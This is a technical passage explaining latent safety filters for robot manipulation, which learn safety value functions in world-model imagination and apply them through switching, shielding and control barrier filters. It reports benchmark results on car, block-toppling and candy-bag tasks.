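Setting γ = 1 gives the previous equation. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the present margin counts.

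### Why an exact solution is out of reach

The car's latent state has 544 numbers, and a grid over all of them would be too large to compute. Almost all of its points would also be useless, because they match no image the camera could take. It makes more sense to estimate V only around latent states that come from real recordings, but the estimate is then an extrapolation everywhere else.

Other methods also avoid a grid. DeepReach, for instance, trains a neural network to satisfy the differential equation of reachability at randomly chosen points. But Hsu and colleagues point out that such methods require a mathematical model of the system, usually one of a particular simple form. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to get the next state from a state and an action, which a world model provides.

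### Training in imagination

With the world model frozen, the algorithm starts each imagined rollout by picking a real observation at random from the recordings and passing it through the encoder. It does not start from an arbitrary vector of 544 numbers, although that would be simpler, because such a vector may not correspond to anything in the world model's training data, and predictions from it would then be meaningless.

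From this starting point, the algorithm tries actions and uses the dynamics model to predict what follows. In the car task it stops after 25 steps, because prediction errors build up and the imagined states drift from the training data. The car moves at 1 metre per second and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a rollout covers 1.25 seconds and 1.25 metres. Seo and colleagues stopped after 20 steps for a similar car and after 30 for a robot arm.

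Every imagined step gives one training example, which consists of a latent state, an action, the margin and the next latent state. The examples train a network called the critic, which estimates Q(z, a), the value of taking action a in state z and doing the best thing from then on. V(z) is the highest Q(z, a) over all actions. Suppose the critic currently rates some action at +0.1. The present margin is +0.8, and the critic's best value at the next state is −0.3. With γ = 0.99, the equation gives

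0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × min{0.8, −0.3} = −0.289,

and the algorithm nudges the critic's estimate from +0.1 towards −0.289. It repeats this with batches of examples, 400,000 times in the car task.

The critic can learn about dangers that are further away than the 25-step limit. In one rollout, a state may lead to a crash ten steps later, so the critic learns to give that state a low value. When another rollout ends near that state, the low value spreads to the states before it. This only works if the recordings contain starting points along the whole way to the danger.

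The car has only three actions (turn left, go straight, turn right), so the critic can rate all three and the fallback policy picks the one rated highest. Taking the highest of several noisy ratings tends to give an overestimate, because it favours whichever rating has the largest upward error. In a safety filter, this would make dangerous states look safe. The team used a standard remedy, double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and another rates it.

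A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so the critic cannot rate them all. For the blocks and the bag of Skittles, the team therefore trained a second network, the actor, to output the action that the critic rates highest. This actor is the fallback policy. If the actor is poor, the critic will underestimate V, because the critic's training examples assume that the actor chooses the later actions. The filter will then classify some states as unsafe even though a better controller could still rescue the bag from them, so it will step in too early and hand control to the same poor actor.

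For the arm tasks, the team also passed the classifier's score through the tanh function, which squeezes it to between −1 and +1. Without this step, two equally harmless scenes could have margins of +2 and +9, and the critic would have to learn this meaningless difference. Squeezing does not solve every problem of scale. Value functions trained this way are unsuitable for smooth filtering, as Nakamura and colleagues showed in their later paper on barrier functions.

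The method has changed little since then. *When World Models Lie* (2026) still describes a latent safety filter as a discounted equation with a learned margin, a critic and an actor.

### Choosing a world model

The method works with any world model that has an encoder and a dynamics model. Nakamura and colleagues used two very different ones.

| | Recurrent model (simulated car) | DINO-WM (real bag) |
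|---|---|---|
| Size of one camera image | 49,152 numbers | 150,528 numbers |
| Size of the latent state | 544 numbers | 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers per camera |
| Encoder | trained on the robot's recordings | ready-made and frozen |
| Information about the past | a running memory | the last three frames |
| Next state | drawn at random | a single prediction |

The recurrent model comes from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents. Its latent state has 544 numbers, of which 512 form a memory that the network updates at every step. The other 32 are sampled randomly to represent what the memory leaves uncertain. For the simulated blocks, the team replaced these 32 numbers with 32 variables that can each take one of 32 values. Each variable is represented by 32 numbers, so the total rises to 1,536.

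DINO-WM cuts each image into 256 square patches, and DINOv2 describes each patch with 384 numbers. This encoding is about two thirds the size of the original image, so it compresses the image only slightly. The bag setup has two cameras, so there are two images to encode at each step. The dynamics model is a transformer (the type of network behind language models). It takes the encoded patches of the last three frames, along with the robot's joint readings and actions, and predicts the encoded patches of the next frame.

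A latent state of 544 numbers simplifies the critic's task, but everything relevant to the hazard has to fit into it, and the encoder has to learn what is relevant from the robot's own recordings. DINOv2, by contrast, can encode objects and surfaces before the robot records anything, so the 1,300 bag trajectories only had to teach the dynamics model how those encodings change when the arm moves.

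One advantage of the recurrent model is that its memory can in principle carry information for much longer than a model that sees only three frames. At 15 frames a second, three frames span less than a fifth of a second. This is long enough to show how fast the bag is moving, but anything that happened earlier is lost unless it is still visible.

The way DINO-WM is usually trained may also make its long rollouts less accurate. During training, the model predicts each frame from real earlier frames. In imagination, it predicts from its own earlier predictions, including their errors, which it was not trained to do.

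The team did not run both models on the same task, so their results don't show which one makes a better filter. Newer designs combine the two. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter for the Unitree G1, a walking robot. The filter uses a transformer for the dynamics and a decoder that reconstructs the camera images. It runs on a separate computer with a high-end graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX 4080), and that computer sends commands to the robot.

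### What discounting costs

The discount makes the equation solvable by trial and error, but it also changes the solution. A longer version of the yanked-bag example shows by how much. Suppose the bag will spill in k steps whatever the robot does. The margin is +1 at every step before the spill and −1 from the spill onwards. Without a discount, the value is −1 at every step.

With a discount, the spilled bag still has value −1. One step before the spill, the value is (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ. Another step back, it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ². In general, the value k steps before the spill is

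V = 1 − 2γ^k.

Reading γ as a probability gives the same result. With probability γ^k, the episode lasts until the spill and the lowest margin is −1. Otherwise, it ends before the spill and the lowest margin is +1.

γ^k shrinks as k grows. Once it falls below one half, the doomed bag has a positive value and the filter treats it as safe.

| Discount γ | Steps before the spill at which a doomed bag looks safe | Time at 15 decisions a second |
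|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5 or more | 0.3 seconds |
| 0.9 | 7 or more | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 or more | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 or more | 46 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 or more | 7.7 minutes |

With γ = 0.9, the filter would detect the danger only in the last half second, perhaps after the yank has made the spill unavoidable. How early it detects the danger also depends on the margins. If the margin before the spill were +2 instead of +1, the filter would miss the danger at 4 or more steps before the spill, instead of 7 or more. This is another reason to restrict the classifier's scores to a fixed range.

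The error from discounting can only raise a value, because the discounted equation mixes the minimum with the present margin, which is never lower than that minimum. Discounting can therefore make a filter miss real dangers, but it cannot cause false alarms.

For tasks in which the robot must reach a target without failing on the way, Hsu and colleagues derived a discounted equation with the opposite bias. If an episode ends early, the robot has usually not reached the target, and this counts against the state. The set of states that the equation marks as good is therefore never too large. To use the equation for the bag, an engineer would have to define a target, such as the bag standing upright on the table, as well as a failure.

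Nakamura and colleagues list a discount of 0.9999 for all their experiments. A yanked bag spills within seconds, so discounting with a horizon of 7.7 minutes has almost no effect on the result, provided that training finds the right solution.

That is harder with a discount so close to 1. Suppose the critic initially assigns every state a value of −1, which is wrong for a bag resting on the table with a margin of +1. Each pass of the exact calculation corrects this a little, and after n passes the resting bag has a value of 1 − 2γ^n. The false alarm disappears after 7 passes with γ = 0.9 and after 6,932 with γ = 0.9999. This is the same formula as before, with passes in place of steps, so a discount that clears false alarms in fewer passes also hides real spills that are fewer steps away.

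Engineers usually raise the discount during training. Seo and colleagues started at 0.85 and ended at 0.9999 for their robot arm. With the low discount, the critic quickly learns roughly correct values for dangers a few steps away, and the higher discounts extend its horizon. But at 0.9999, the present margin has a weight of only 0.0001 in each update. A neural network's errors are normally much larger than that, so the proof that the equation has only one solution gives little protection in practice.

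### Alternatives to the standard discount

A different kind of discount keeps the sign of V correct. It multiplies each future margin by γ for every step of delay, which shrinks distant margins without changing their signs. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this discount for tasks with a target, including a race between two small drones. They proved that the sign is correct for any γ below 1, so there is no need to raise the discount in stages. Nakamura and colleagues used Li and colleagues' software for their arm experiments but kept the older equation.

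El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proved a similar result for reaching or avoiding a single set. For avoidance in discrete time, the equation becomes

V(z) = min{ l(z), γ max over a of V(z′) }.

In the chain above, a bag that will spill in k steps now has value −γ^k, which is negative however far away the spill is but soon becomes tiny. With γ = 0.9, it is about −0.0007 at 69 steps. If there is no time limit, a bag that can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 0, because its margins also shrink towards zero. A critic would need extremely small errors to tell the two bags apart. The correct sign is useful when the value is computed exactly, but a learned filter would still need a γ close to 1.

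Another weakness of the standard method is that each update passes information back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a trajectory for a random number of steps and records the worst margin along the way. It then compares that margin with the critic's estimate at the last state, or sometimes leaves the estimate out. A parameter λ sets the average number of steps, which is 100 for λ = 0.99. Sometimes leaving out the estimate is enough to guarantee a unique solution, so the engineer can raise λ to make the values more accurate without losing that guarantee.

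Tests of the method used a simulated Unitree G1 balancing on flat ground, walking over rough ground or avoiding flying balls. They measured how early after a disturbance the value function predicted the fall or collision, as a share of the longest possible warning.

| Training method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Flying balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discount, one step | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| No discount, one step | 26% | 22% | 24% |
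| Multi-step, 2 steps on average | 57% | 52% | 45% |
| Multi-step, 20 steps on average | 99.97% | 96% | 99% |
| Multi-step, 100 steps on average | 99.98% | 98% | 99% |

The one-step method did almost as badly without the discount as with it, so slow learning caused most of the lost warning time. But training lasted only 2,000 updates, and the one-step methods would probably have caught up somewhat with more. The multi-step method's advantage was also smaller on the real robot. With λ = 0.99, it gave 81% of the possible warning time when someone pushed the robot, compared with 62% for the standard method. When balls were thrown at the robot, it gave 74%, compared with 14%.

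Chen and colleagues evaluated a fixed walking policy and did not train a fallback policy or use a world model's imagination. Their results are still encouraging for latent filters, because trajectories averaging 20 steps worked nearly as well as those averaging 100. Most trajectories with the shorter average would fit into the car task's 25-step rollouts, although their lengths are drawn at random and some are much longer. On flat ground, capping the length at 50 steps made almost no difference.

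### The car benchmark

Nobody knows the true unsafe set for a real bag, so the learned set can't be checked against it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also tested their method on a problem simple enough to solve on a grid. A simulated car drives at constant speed and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car's true state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading.

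The latent filter received an overhead image of the scene and the car's heading, but not its position. The team trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random driving, each up to 100 steps. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same reinforcement learning method but gave it the true state, equations of motion and distance to the obstacle.

| | Filter using images | Filter using the true state |
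|---|---|---|
| Safe states marked safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Safe states marked unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe states marked unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Unsafe states marked safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Starting states kept safe | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The almost perfect F1 scores are for detecting safe states. Because 78% of all states are safe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score about 0.88. For detecting unsafe states, the same figures give F1 scores of about 0.95 for the filter using images and 0.96 for the other filter. Both scores are still good, and the gap between them remains small.

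The filter using images made more mistakes overall, but most were false alarms. It missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, while the filter using the true state missed 5%. At least in this task, there is no sign that using images makes a filter miss more unsafe states.

The last row of the table shows how the fallback policies performed. The team ran each policy from 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The policy using the true state had perfect information, so its four failures must come from the reinforcement learning. The policy using images failed ten times, and the difference of six is a rough measure of how many failures the world model's errors added.

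The benchmark shows that a value function learned in imagination can come close to the true one when the world model is good, but the conditions were favourable. The image and heading together give everything that matters, and the simulator's labels had no errors. Random driving covered all the relevant situations, and the filter did worse when the team removed some of them from the data. The car has only three actions, so the benchmark did not test the actor network that the arm tasks depend on. It also did not test DINO-WM. In the bag task, by contrast, the contents are hidden, a person labelled the images, and the fallback policy has to choose among infinitely many movements.

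For the simulated blocks, the team could only check whether the value function behaved sensibly. In the 28-step sequence where the classifier flagged only the last step, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The method should provide this kind of early warning, but it is hard to tell whether step 14 was the right moment. An engineer could return the simulator to an earlier or later step and try to stop the blocks from toppling. Success would prove that failure was still avoidable at that step, but an unsuccessful attempt would not prove it was unavoidable, because a better controller might have succeeded.

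## Overriding unsafe actions with a fallback policy

Training produces a critic and a fallback policy. The simplest way to use them on a robot is a switching filter, which either passes the nominal policy's action unchanged or replaces it with the fallback policy's action. Control engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it does not override the nominal policy until the last safe moment.

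### The switching rule

The filter of Nakamura and colleagues repeats the same steps at every moment of decision. The encoder turns the newest camera images into a latent state z. The nominal policy proposes an action a, the latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′, and the critic estimates V(z′). The robot then executes

- a, if V(z′) > ε,
- the fallback policy's action in z, otherwise.

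The engineer chooses the threshold ε in advance. The filter runs the check again at the next step, so the nominal policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes.

The simplest textbook filter checks the value of the current state, so it would react to a yank only after the arm had carried it out. A filter that checks the predicted state z′ can stop the yank before it happens. One prediction is enough because the value function V already accounts for everything that could happen after z′. In the bag example, that prediction covers a fifteenth of a second.

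The check has to fit into one time step. Tabbara and colleagues timed their language-conditioned filter, which had 50 milliseconds per decision. Encoding the images and the constraint took about 42 milliseconds, and the critic and the fallback policy took less than half a millisecond each, so switching to the fallback just fit within the limit. They also tried a gentler rule that samples 100 actions from the fallback policy and looks for a safe one close to the nominal action, but this took about 220 milliseconds. The delay did no harm in their experiments because the simulator waited for the filter, but a real arm would keep moving.

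### Choosing the threshold

With an exact value function, the threshold ε could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for numerical errors and delays. The values in these tasks lie between −1 and +1, like the classifier's squeezed scores. They are not distances or probabilities, so an engineer who retrains the classifier may need a different threshold for the same amount of caution.

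The safety argument still holds with a higher threshold. If V is exact, some action always keeps the value from falling, so the fallback policy can keep the value above 0.4 forever if it starts there. A higher threshold also offsets some of the error from discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.4, the filter misclassifies the doomed bag as safe only if the spill is at least 120 steps away, instead of 69.

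However, the robot can no longer enter states with values between zero and ε, even though it could still avoid failure from them. In the toy example with four states, a threshold of +2 would forbid the slow lift, so the robot would never lift the bag off the table.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tests a filter in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The filter can replace each set of five pushes with braking. It uses a classifier's hazard score instead of a safety value function, and conformal calibration sets its threshold from 598 recorded hazards. The table shows how many safe actions the filter refused when it used the planner's own latent state.

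| Share of hazards the filter may miss | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 67% |

The strictest level also requires at least 499 recorded hazards, which would be hard to collect for anything that breaks.

With the 2% setting, the planner drove the ball in 150 runs. The share that ended with the ball touching a wall fell from 37% to 1%, and the share that ended at a block placed in the maze fell from 11% to 3%. But in the 109 runs where the goal was reachable, the ball reached it only 39% of the time, compared with 72% without a filter. In the other 61%, the ball had reached neither the goal nor an obstacle after 60 actions. This happened in only 22% of runs with a reference filter that read the block's position from the simulator, so most of these failures came from information missing from the latent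 state. These results come from one maze and one world model.

A high threshold makes the filter cautious everywhere, even where the world model predicts well. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, add caution only where the outcome is uncertain. They train the fallback policy against an imaginary opponent that picks the worst of the plausible next latent states. For example, when a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the same motion may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. On a real arm, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The filter in *When World Models Lie* makes a similar adjustment while the robot works. It compares recent predictions with what the cameras then showed, and uses the lowest value within a range that reflects the prediction errors.

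### Preparing a backup plan

A safety value function accounts for every way the robot could still avoid failure. An engineer can instead prepare one fallback, such as lowering the bag to the table, and allow an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed this method for robots with known dynamics.

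Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. A recovery policy tries to bring the robot to a safe resting state, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. For a walking robot, the recovery policy would bring it to a stop and the equilibrium policy would keep it standing. Before each action, the shield simulates the action followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot comes to rest without failing, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

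Bastani used the usual recursive argument for safety filters to prove that the robot stays safe forever if it starts at rest and the simulation is exact. The recovery policy can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the filter tests it in simulation every time. A bad recovery policy makes the robot slower or more cautious but not less safe. Without a recovery policy, the robot could never leave its resting states, because no other state would pass the check.

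A shield and a value function can give different results for the same state. If tilting the bag would save the sweets but the backup plan only lowers it, the shield treats the state as lost, although its true value is positive. But the shield tests the backup plan that the robot will actually use, whereas a critic runs no such test and can overestimate a state. The shield needs up to N predictions per decision, while the switching filter needs one.

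A world model's simulation is inexact, and its errors build up over a rollout, so shielding in imagination suits hazards with a quick escape, such as braking in the maze. At run time, the maze filter replaces the simulation with a classifier. The team trained it to predict, from the latent state and the action, whether the ball would touch something during the ten braking actions that follow the five pushes. They evaluated it on stricter labels that also counted contacts during the pushes. In all 2,500 rollouts the team checked, the ball was at rest after the ten braking actions and touched nothing later.

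*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. Once the backup plan takes over, the shield keeps using it as long as the plan still passes the check. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses a planner, to look for the route back to safety that earns the most reward. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that all of these methods need a description of the safe states to plan towards. For a soft bag, that description would also have to be learned from examples.

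*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies this idea to large vision-language-action models for robots. Its filter first simulates the short sequence of actions the model proposes. If the simulation predicts a violation, the filter simulates the model's other candidates. It runs a prepared fallback only when every candidate looks unsafe and the fallback is predicted to cause fewer violations. On a set of long simulated tasks, the filter reduced task success from 88% to 83%, but the share of runs that were both successful and safe rose by 19.5 percentage points. Choosing among the model's own candidates without a fallback did 9.5 points worse than the full filter. The filter requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state for each test, which a physical robot cannot do.

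### The block-toppling test

Nakamura and colleagues compared their switching filter with an unfiltered policy and a different kind of critic in a simulated task. A robot arm has to pick up a green block that stands between two red ones, close to both. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them, so a collision-avoidance filter would forbid contact that the task needs. The nominal policy was a Dreamer agent rewarded for lifting the green block and penalized for toppling a red one. The team had tuned these rewards to get a capable policy.

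The rival critic came from SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, designed for robots that learn new tasks. In the original method, a robot first practises where failures do little harm, and a critic learns to estimate the probability of a future failure:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the policy takes next. When the robot then learns a new task, it may only choose actions with an estimated risk below a threshold.

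Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on the behaviour of a policy that already obeys the critic's limits. If they used data from a reckless policy, a careful action might look dangerous because reckless ones came after it. Their method needs no separate rescue policy, but Nakamura and colleagues added one that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk for their comparison. They trained both critics in the same world model with the same failure classifier, so the comparison mainly concerns what the critics learn.

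Each controller attempted the task from 50 starting positions:

| Controller | Lifted the green block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs in which blocks toppled from 18 to 10 and left no run unfinished. With the stricter SQRL filter, blocks toppled in 11 runs, but the filter left 35 unfinished. Comparing only the violations would miss this difference.

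With 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap, running from about 24% to 50% for the unfiltered policy and from 11% to 33% for the latent filter. The latent filter and the looser SQRL setting differ by only four runs, which could easily be due to chance. The increase in unfinished runs from 4% to 70% is far too large to be due to chance.

SQRL is probably sensitive to its threshold because of what its critic measures. An exact risk critic gives zero to every state from which its policy is certain to escape, however narrowly. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 are both just above zero, so a small error in the critic can push many ordinary states over the threshold. A safety value function instead gives safe states a range of positive values. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports the same weakness on a simple problem with a known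 solution, where SQRL found most of the safe states but its accuracy depended heavily on a well-chosen threshold. However, Nakamura and colleagues tested their own filter at only one threshold in the block task, so their results do not show how much less sensitive it is.

The filter needs a threshold above zero, as the replayed sequence shows. When V turned negative at step 14, the robot had already hit the red blocks hard enough to bring them down, and they lay flat at step 28. If V was right, the fallback policy could not have prevented the fall from step 14 on. The 0.4 threshold is meant to make the filter take over earlier, while V is still positive.

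The filter still failed in a fifth of the runs. Nakamura and colleagues attribute such failures to the world model, which sometimes mispredicts the consequences of an action. The critic then gives a high value to a future that will not happen, and the switching rule allows the action.

### The candy-bag robot

On the real robot, a person first acted as the nominal policy, moving the arm with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. The person could do anything with the open bag of Skittles. Without the filter, a sharp pull on the closed end emptied the bag onto the table. With the filter on, the same pull made the value drop below 0.3, and the fallback policy stopped the lift. When the person held the closed end and moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the motion. Since the rule can only pass an action or replace it, the slowing must have come from brief takeovers by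 the fallback policy. When the person lifted the bag by its open end, the filter did not intervene.

These demonstrations did not include counts of successes and failures. To measure the filter's effect, the team trained two policies to imitate people. The strong policy learned from 100 lifts in which a person gripped the bag in the middle and spilled nothing. The weak policy learned from 100 lifts by the closed end, with the bag sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out, and so it learned a grasp that empties an open bag. The team ran each policy with and without the filter until it had 15 runs with a successful grasp, and counted a run as a failure if even one sweet fell out.

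| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 (73%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Strong | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The spills also became smaller. The unfiltered weak policy often lost about 85% of the bag. With the filter, three of the four spills involved a single sweet, and the worst was 24% of the bag. The strong policy lost one sweet in one run with the filter and one sweet in one run without it.

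If the filter had no effect on the weak policy, a gap as large as that between 11 and 4 spills would occur in about 3% of such experiments. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, because 4 spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%. For the strong policy, 1 spill in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 30%. The filter did not stop the strong policy from lifting the bag, but these runs are too few to detect a small change in its spill rate.

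The figures for the weak policy also don't show whether the robot finished its task. The team counted only runs with a successful grasp and measured only spills, so a run in which the robot grasped the bag but never lifted it would count as spill-free. Stalling is a known problem with switching filters, because the nominal policy can keep proposing an action that the filter rejects.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the small spills to the bag, which hides the position of the sweets from the cameras. They show a worse failure in which neither camera could see the bag's opening. The filter also failed to prevent spills from some stiffer bags of other sweets.

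### Constraining the policy instead

An engineer can also build the safety limit into the nominal policy, so that no filter has to correct it. The usual formulation gives the robot a cost c_t at each step, for example 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle, and looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] < d,

where r_t is the reward and d is the largest total cost allowed on average.

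Most methods replace the limit d on cost with a penalty. The policy maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and the training algorithm raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have to guess λ.

A limit on average violations permits some violations. If d allows one spill in ten lifts, the policy can spill every difficult bag and still meet the limit, as long as only a tenth of the bags are difficult. A safety value function depends on the worst moment of each trajectory, so clean lifts can't make up for a spill. The sum has an advantage when damage accumulates, as with a cupboard hinge that breaks after ten knocks, because it includes every knock.

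Because costs are never negative, setting d to zero would allow practically no violations. But Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that when d is near zero, existing methods often either exceed the limit or fail to complete the task.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, applied a limit on average cost to a robot that learns from camera images. Their world model predicts the next image, the reward and whether the next step will violate the constraint. Predicting violations pushes safety information into the latent state. One critic estimates future reward and another future cost, and λ sets the balance between them. Hogewind and colleagues criticise LAMBDA, an earlier method, for being so pessimistic that it stays below its cost budget and gives up reward, though this would hardly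 be a fault in a safety filter.

SafeDreamer is designed to keep cost near zero. In one version, the agent plans at every step by trying many action sequences in its world model and estimating the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward. If too few do, it keeps those with the lowest cost and ignores reward until it finds safer ones. Planning takes time, so another version uses imagined 15-step rollouts to train a policy that acts without planning. On five simulated tasks with camera images, this faster version earned about as much reward as methods like LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost.

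That result took 2 million interaction steps per task, and Huang and colleagues name as a limitation that the agent has to start again for every new task. A latent filter trains on a fixed set of recordings, so its training causes no new failures.

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds the constraint into the planner and comes close to shielding. The planner tries out action sequences in a learned latent space and accepts a plan only if it meets two conditions. Every state along the way must be unlikely to violate the constraint, according to a classifier trained on examples. The final state must be likely to belong to a learned safe set, made up of states from which the robot has completed the task before. The robot can therefore fall back on something that has already worked, and the safe set grows as the robot succeeds from new states.

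In three simulated tasks, LS3 succeeded in 99%, 87% and 65% of its training runs, compared with 82%, 74% and 37% without the safe set. The full method violated constraints in 0.5%, 10% and 11% of runs. In the third task, pushing three blocks in turn, a rival method with a simple penalty violated constraints in only 3% of runs, but it completed the task in just 43%. Wilcox and colleagues explain that it seldom got close enough to the danger to violate a constraint. They also tested the methods on a surgical robot that had to guide a cable around an obstacle, and only LS3 learned the task.

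LS3's safe set consists of states from which the robot has reached one particular goal, so a new goal requires new demonstrations and a new set, even if the obstacle has not moved. By contrast, Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter, without retraining, on actions from a person, a weak policy and a strong policy.

Two later methods narrow some of these differences, though each still produces a policy for one task. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) trains a policy together with a barrier-like function of the latent state, so that the limit applies to each state rather than to an average total. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy entirely on recorded data, inside a world model that also predicts how safe each imagined moment is.

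Constrained training does have one advantage over a switching filter, which is that it can teach the policy a safe way to act, such as grasping the bag by its open end. The weak imitation policy never learned this grasp, and the filter could only stop it from lifting the closed end. Engineers can also combine the two methods. In the block task, the nominal policy was trained with a penalty, and the filter still prevented some of the remaining topplings.

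## Adjusting actions smoothly with a latent control barrier function

With a switching filter, a robot can avoid every spill and still fail to lift the bag. The first tests of the candy-bag robot measured only spills, so they could not show these failures. Nakamura and colleagues measured them in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a paper for the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. Their nominal policy spilled sweets in 62% of runs and lifted the bag safely in the other 38%. A switching filter stopped all the spills, but the robot still lifted the bag in only 38% of runs and stalled in the rest.

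The fallback policy replaces the whole action, so the task is likely to stall. For example, the nominal policy may propose pulling the closed end of the bag upwards, which is dangerous, while also sliding the bag along the table, which is harmless. The fallback policy cancels both, so the bag stays where it is. A filter that removed only the upward pull would let the task continue. The team built such a filter from a control barrier function over latent states and called it LatentCBF.

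### The nearest action that passes

At each step, LatentCBF looks for the action a that solves

minimise ‖a − a_nom‖ subject to Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (V(z) − ε).

Here a_nom is the nominal policy's action, and ‖a − a_nom‖ is its distance from a. Q(z, a) is the critic's value for taking action a in latent state z. V(z) is the critic's value for the fallback policy's action, which should be the highest value available. The small number ε allows for errors in the critic, and α, the constant from the definition of a control barrier function, limits how fast the value may fall.

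Suppose V(z) is 0.6, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85. An action then needs a value of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.52. A switching filter with the same ε would accept any action with a value of at least 0.05. If the nominal policy proposes a steep lift with a value of 0.3, the switching filter accepts it, while LatentCBF looks for a gentler movement close to it. If the value falls as far as LatentCBF allows at every step, 20% of the original distance above ε is left after ten steps. With α = 0.925, 46% is left. The team used both values of α on the robot.

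The textbook barrier condition limits the value of the next state, so checking it requires a prediction for every candidate action. Using the critic Q avoids this prediction. If Q is exact and undiscounted, it equals the smaller of the present margin and V(z′), the value of the next state. The present margin is never below V(z), so when V(z) is at least ε, the margin always passes the test and only V(z′) can fail it. Applying the condition to Q therefore allows the same actions as applying it to V(z′).

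*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) introduced this form of the condition for people who share control of a car with a computer. The paper proves that with the exact value function, a robot that starts in a safe state always has at least one action that meets the condition. In a test with 83 people in a racing simulator, drivers with a learned version of the smooth filter had more control, comfort and satisfaction than drivers with a switching filter, and they were at least as safe. But the proofs do not cover the learned value function that these drivers used.

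A barrier can also be derived from one fixed backup controller instead of the best possible behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a value function equal to the lowest margin the system reaches under that controller. Without a discount, this function also satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition. Its safe set contains only the states from which that controller succeeds, so it can be much smaller than the set for the best possible behaviour. LatentCBF is designed to approximate the larger set but uses a discount of 0.995, so even perfect training would only approximate the exact value function.

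### Two problems with the original value functions

Nakamura and colleagues found two reasons why reusing the original latent filter's critic in the inequality works badly.

The margin function can keep the filter from adjusting actions smoothly, because the classifier's hinge loss can leave nearly all safe images with about the same margin. In the extreme case, every safe state has a margin of +1 and every failure has a margin of −1, so V is +1 wherever the robot can still avoid failure and −1 everywhere else. From a state with V = +1, each action leads either to a state with V = +1, which passes for any α, or to one with V = −1, which fails for any α. The filter then accepts everything until the last safe moment, just like a switching filter, and changing α has no effect.

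To rule out errors in the world model or the reinforcement learning as the cause, the team reproduced the effect using a grid solver and a car with known dynamics. In their example, all the candidate steering actions had similarly high values when the margin came from a classifier. With a smooth margin, about half had visibly lower values, so the filter could distinguish safer actions from riskier ones.

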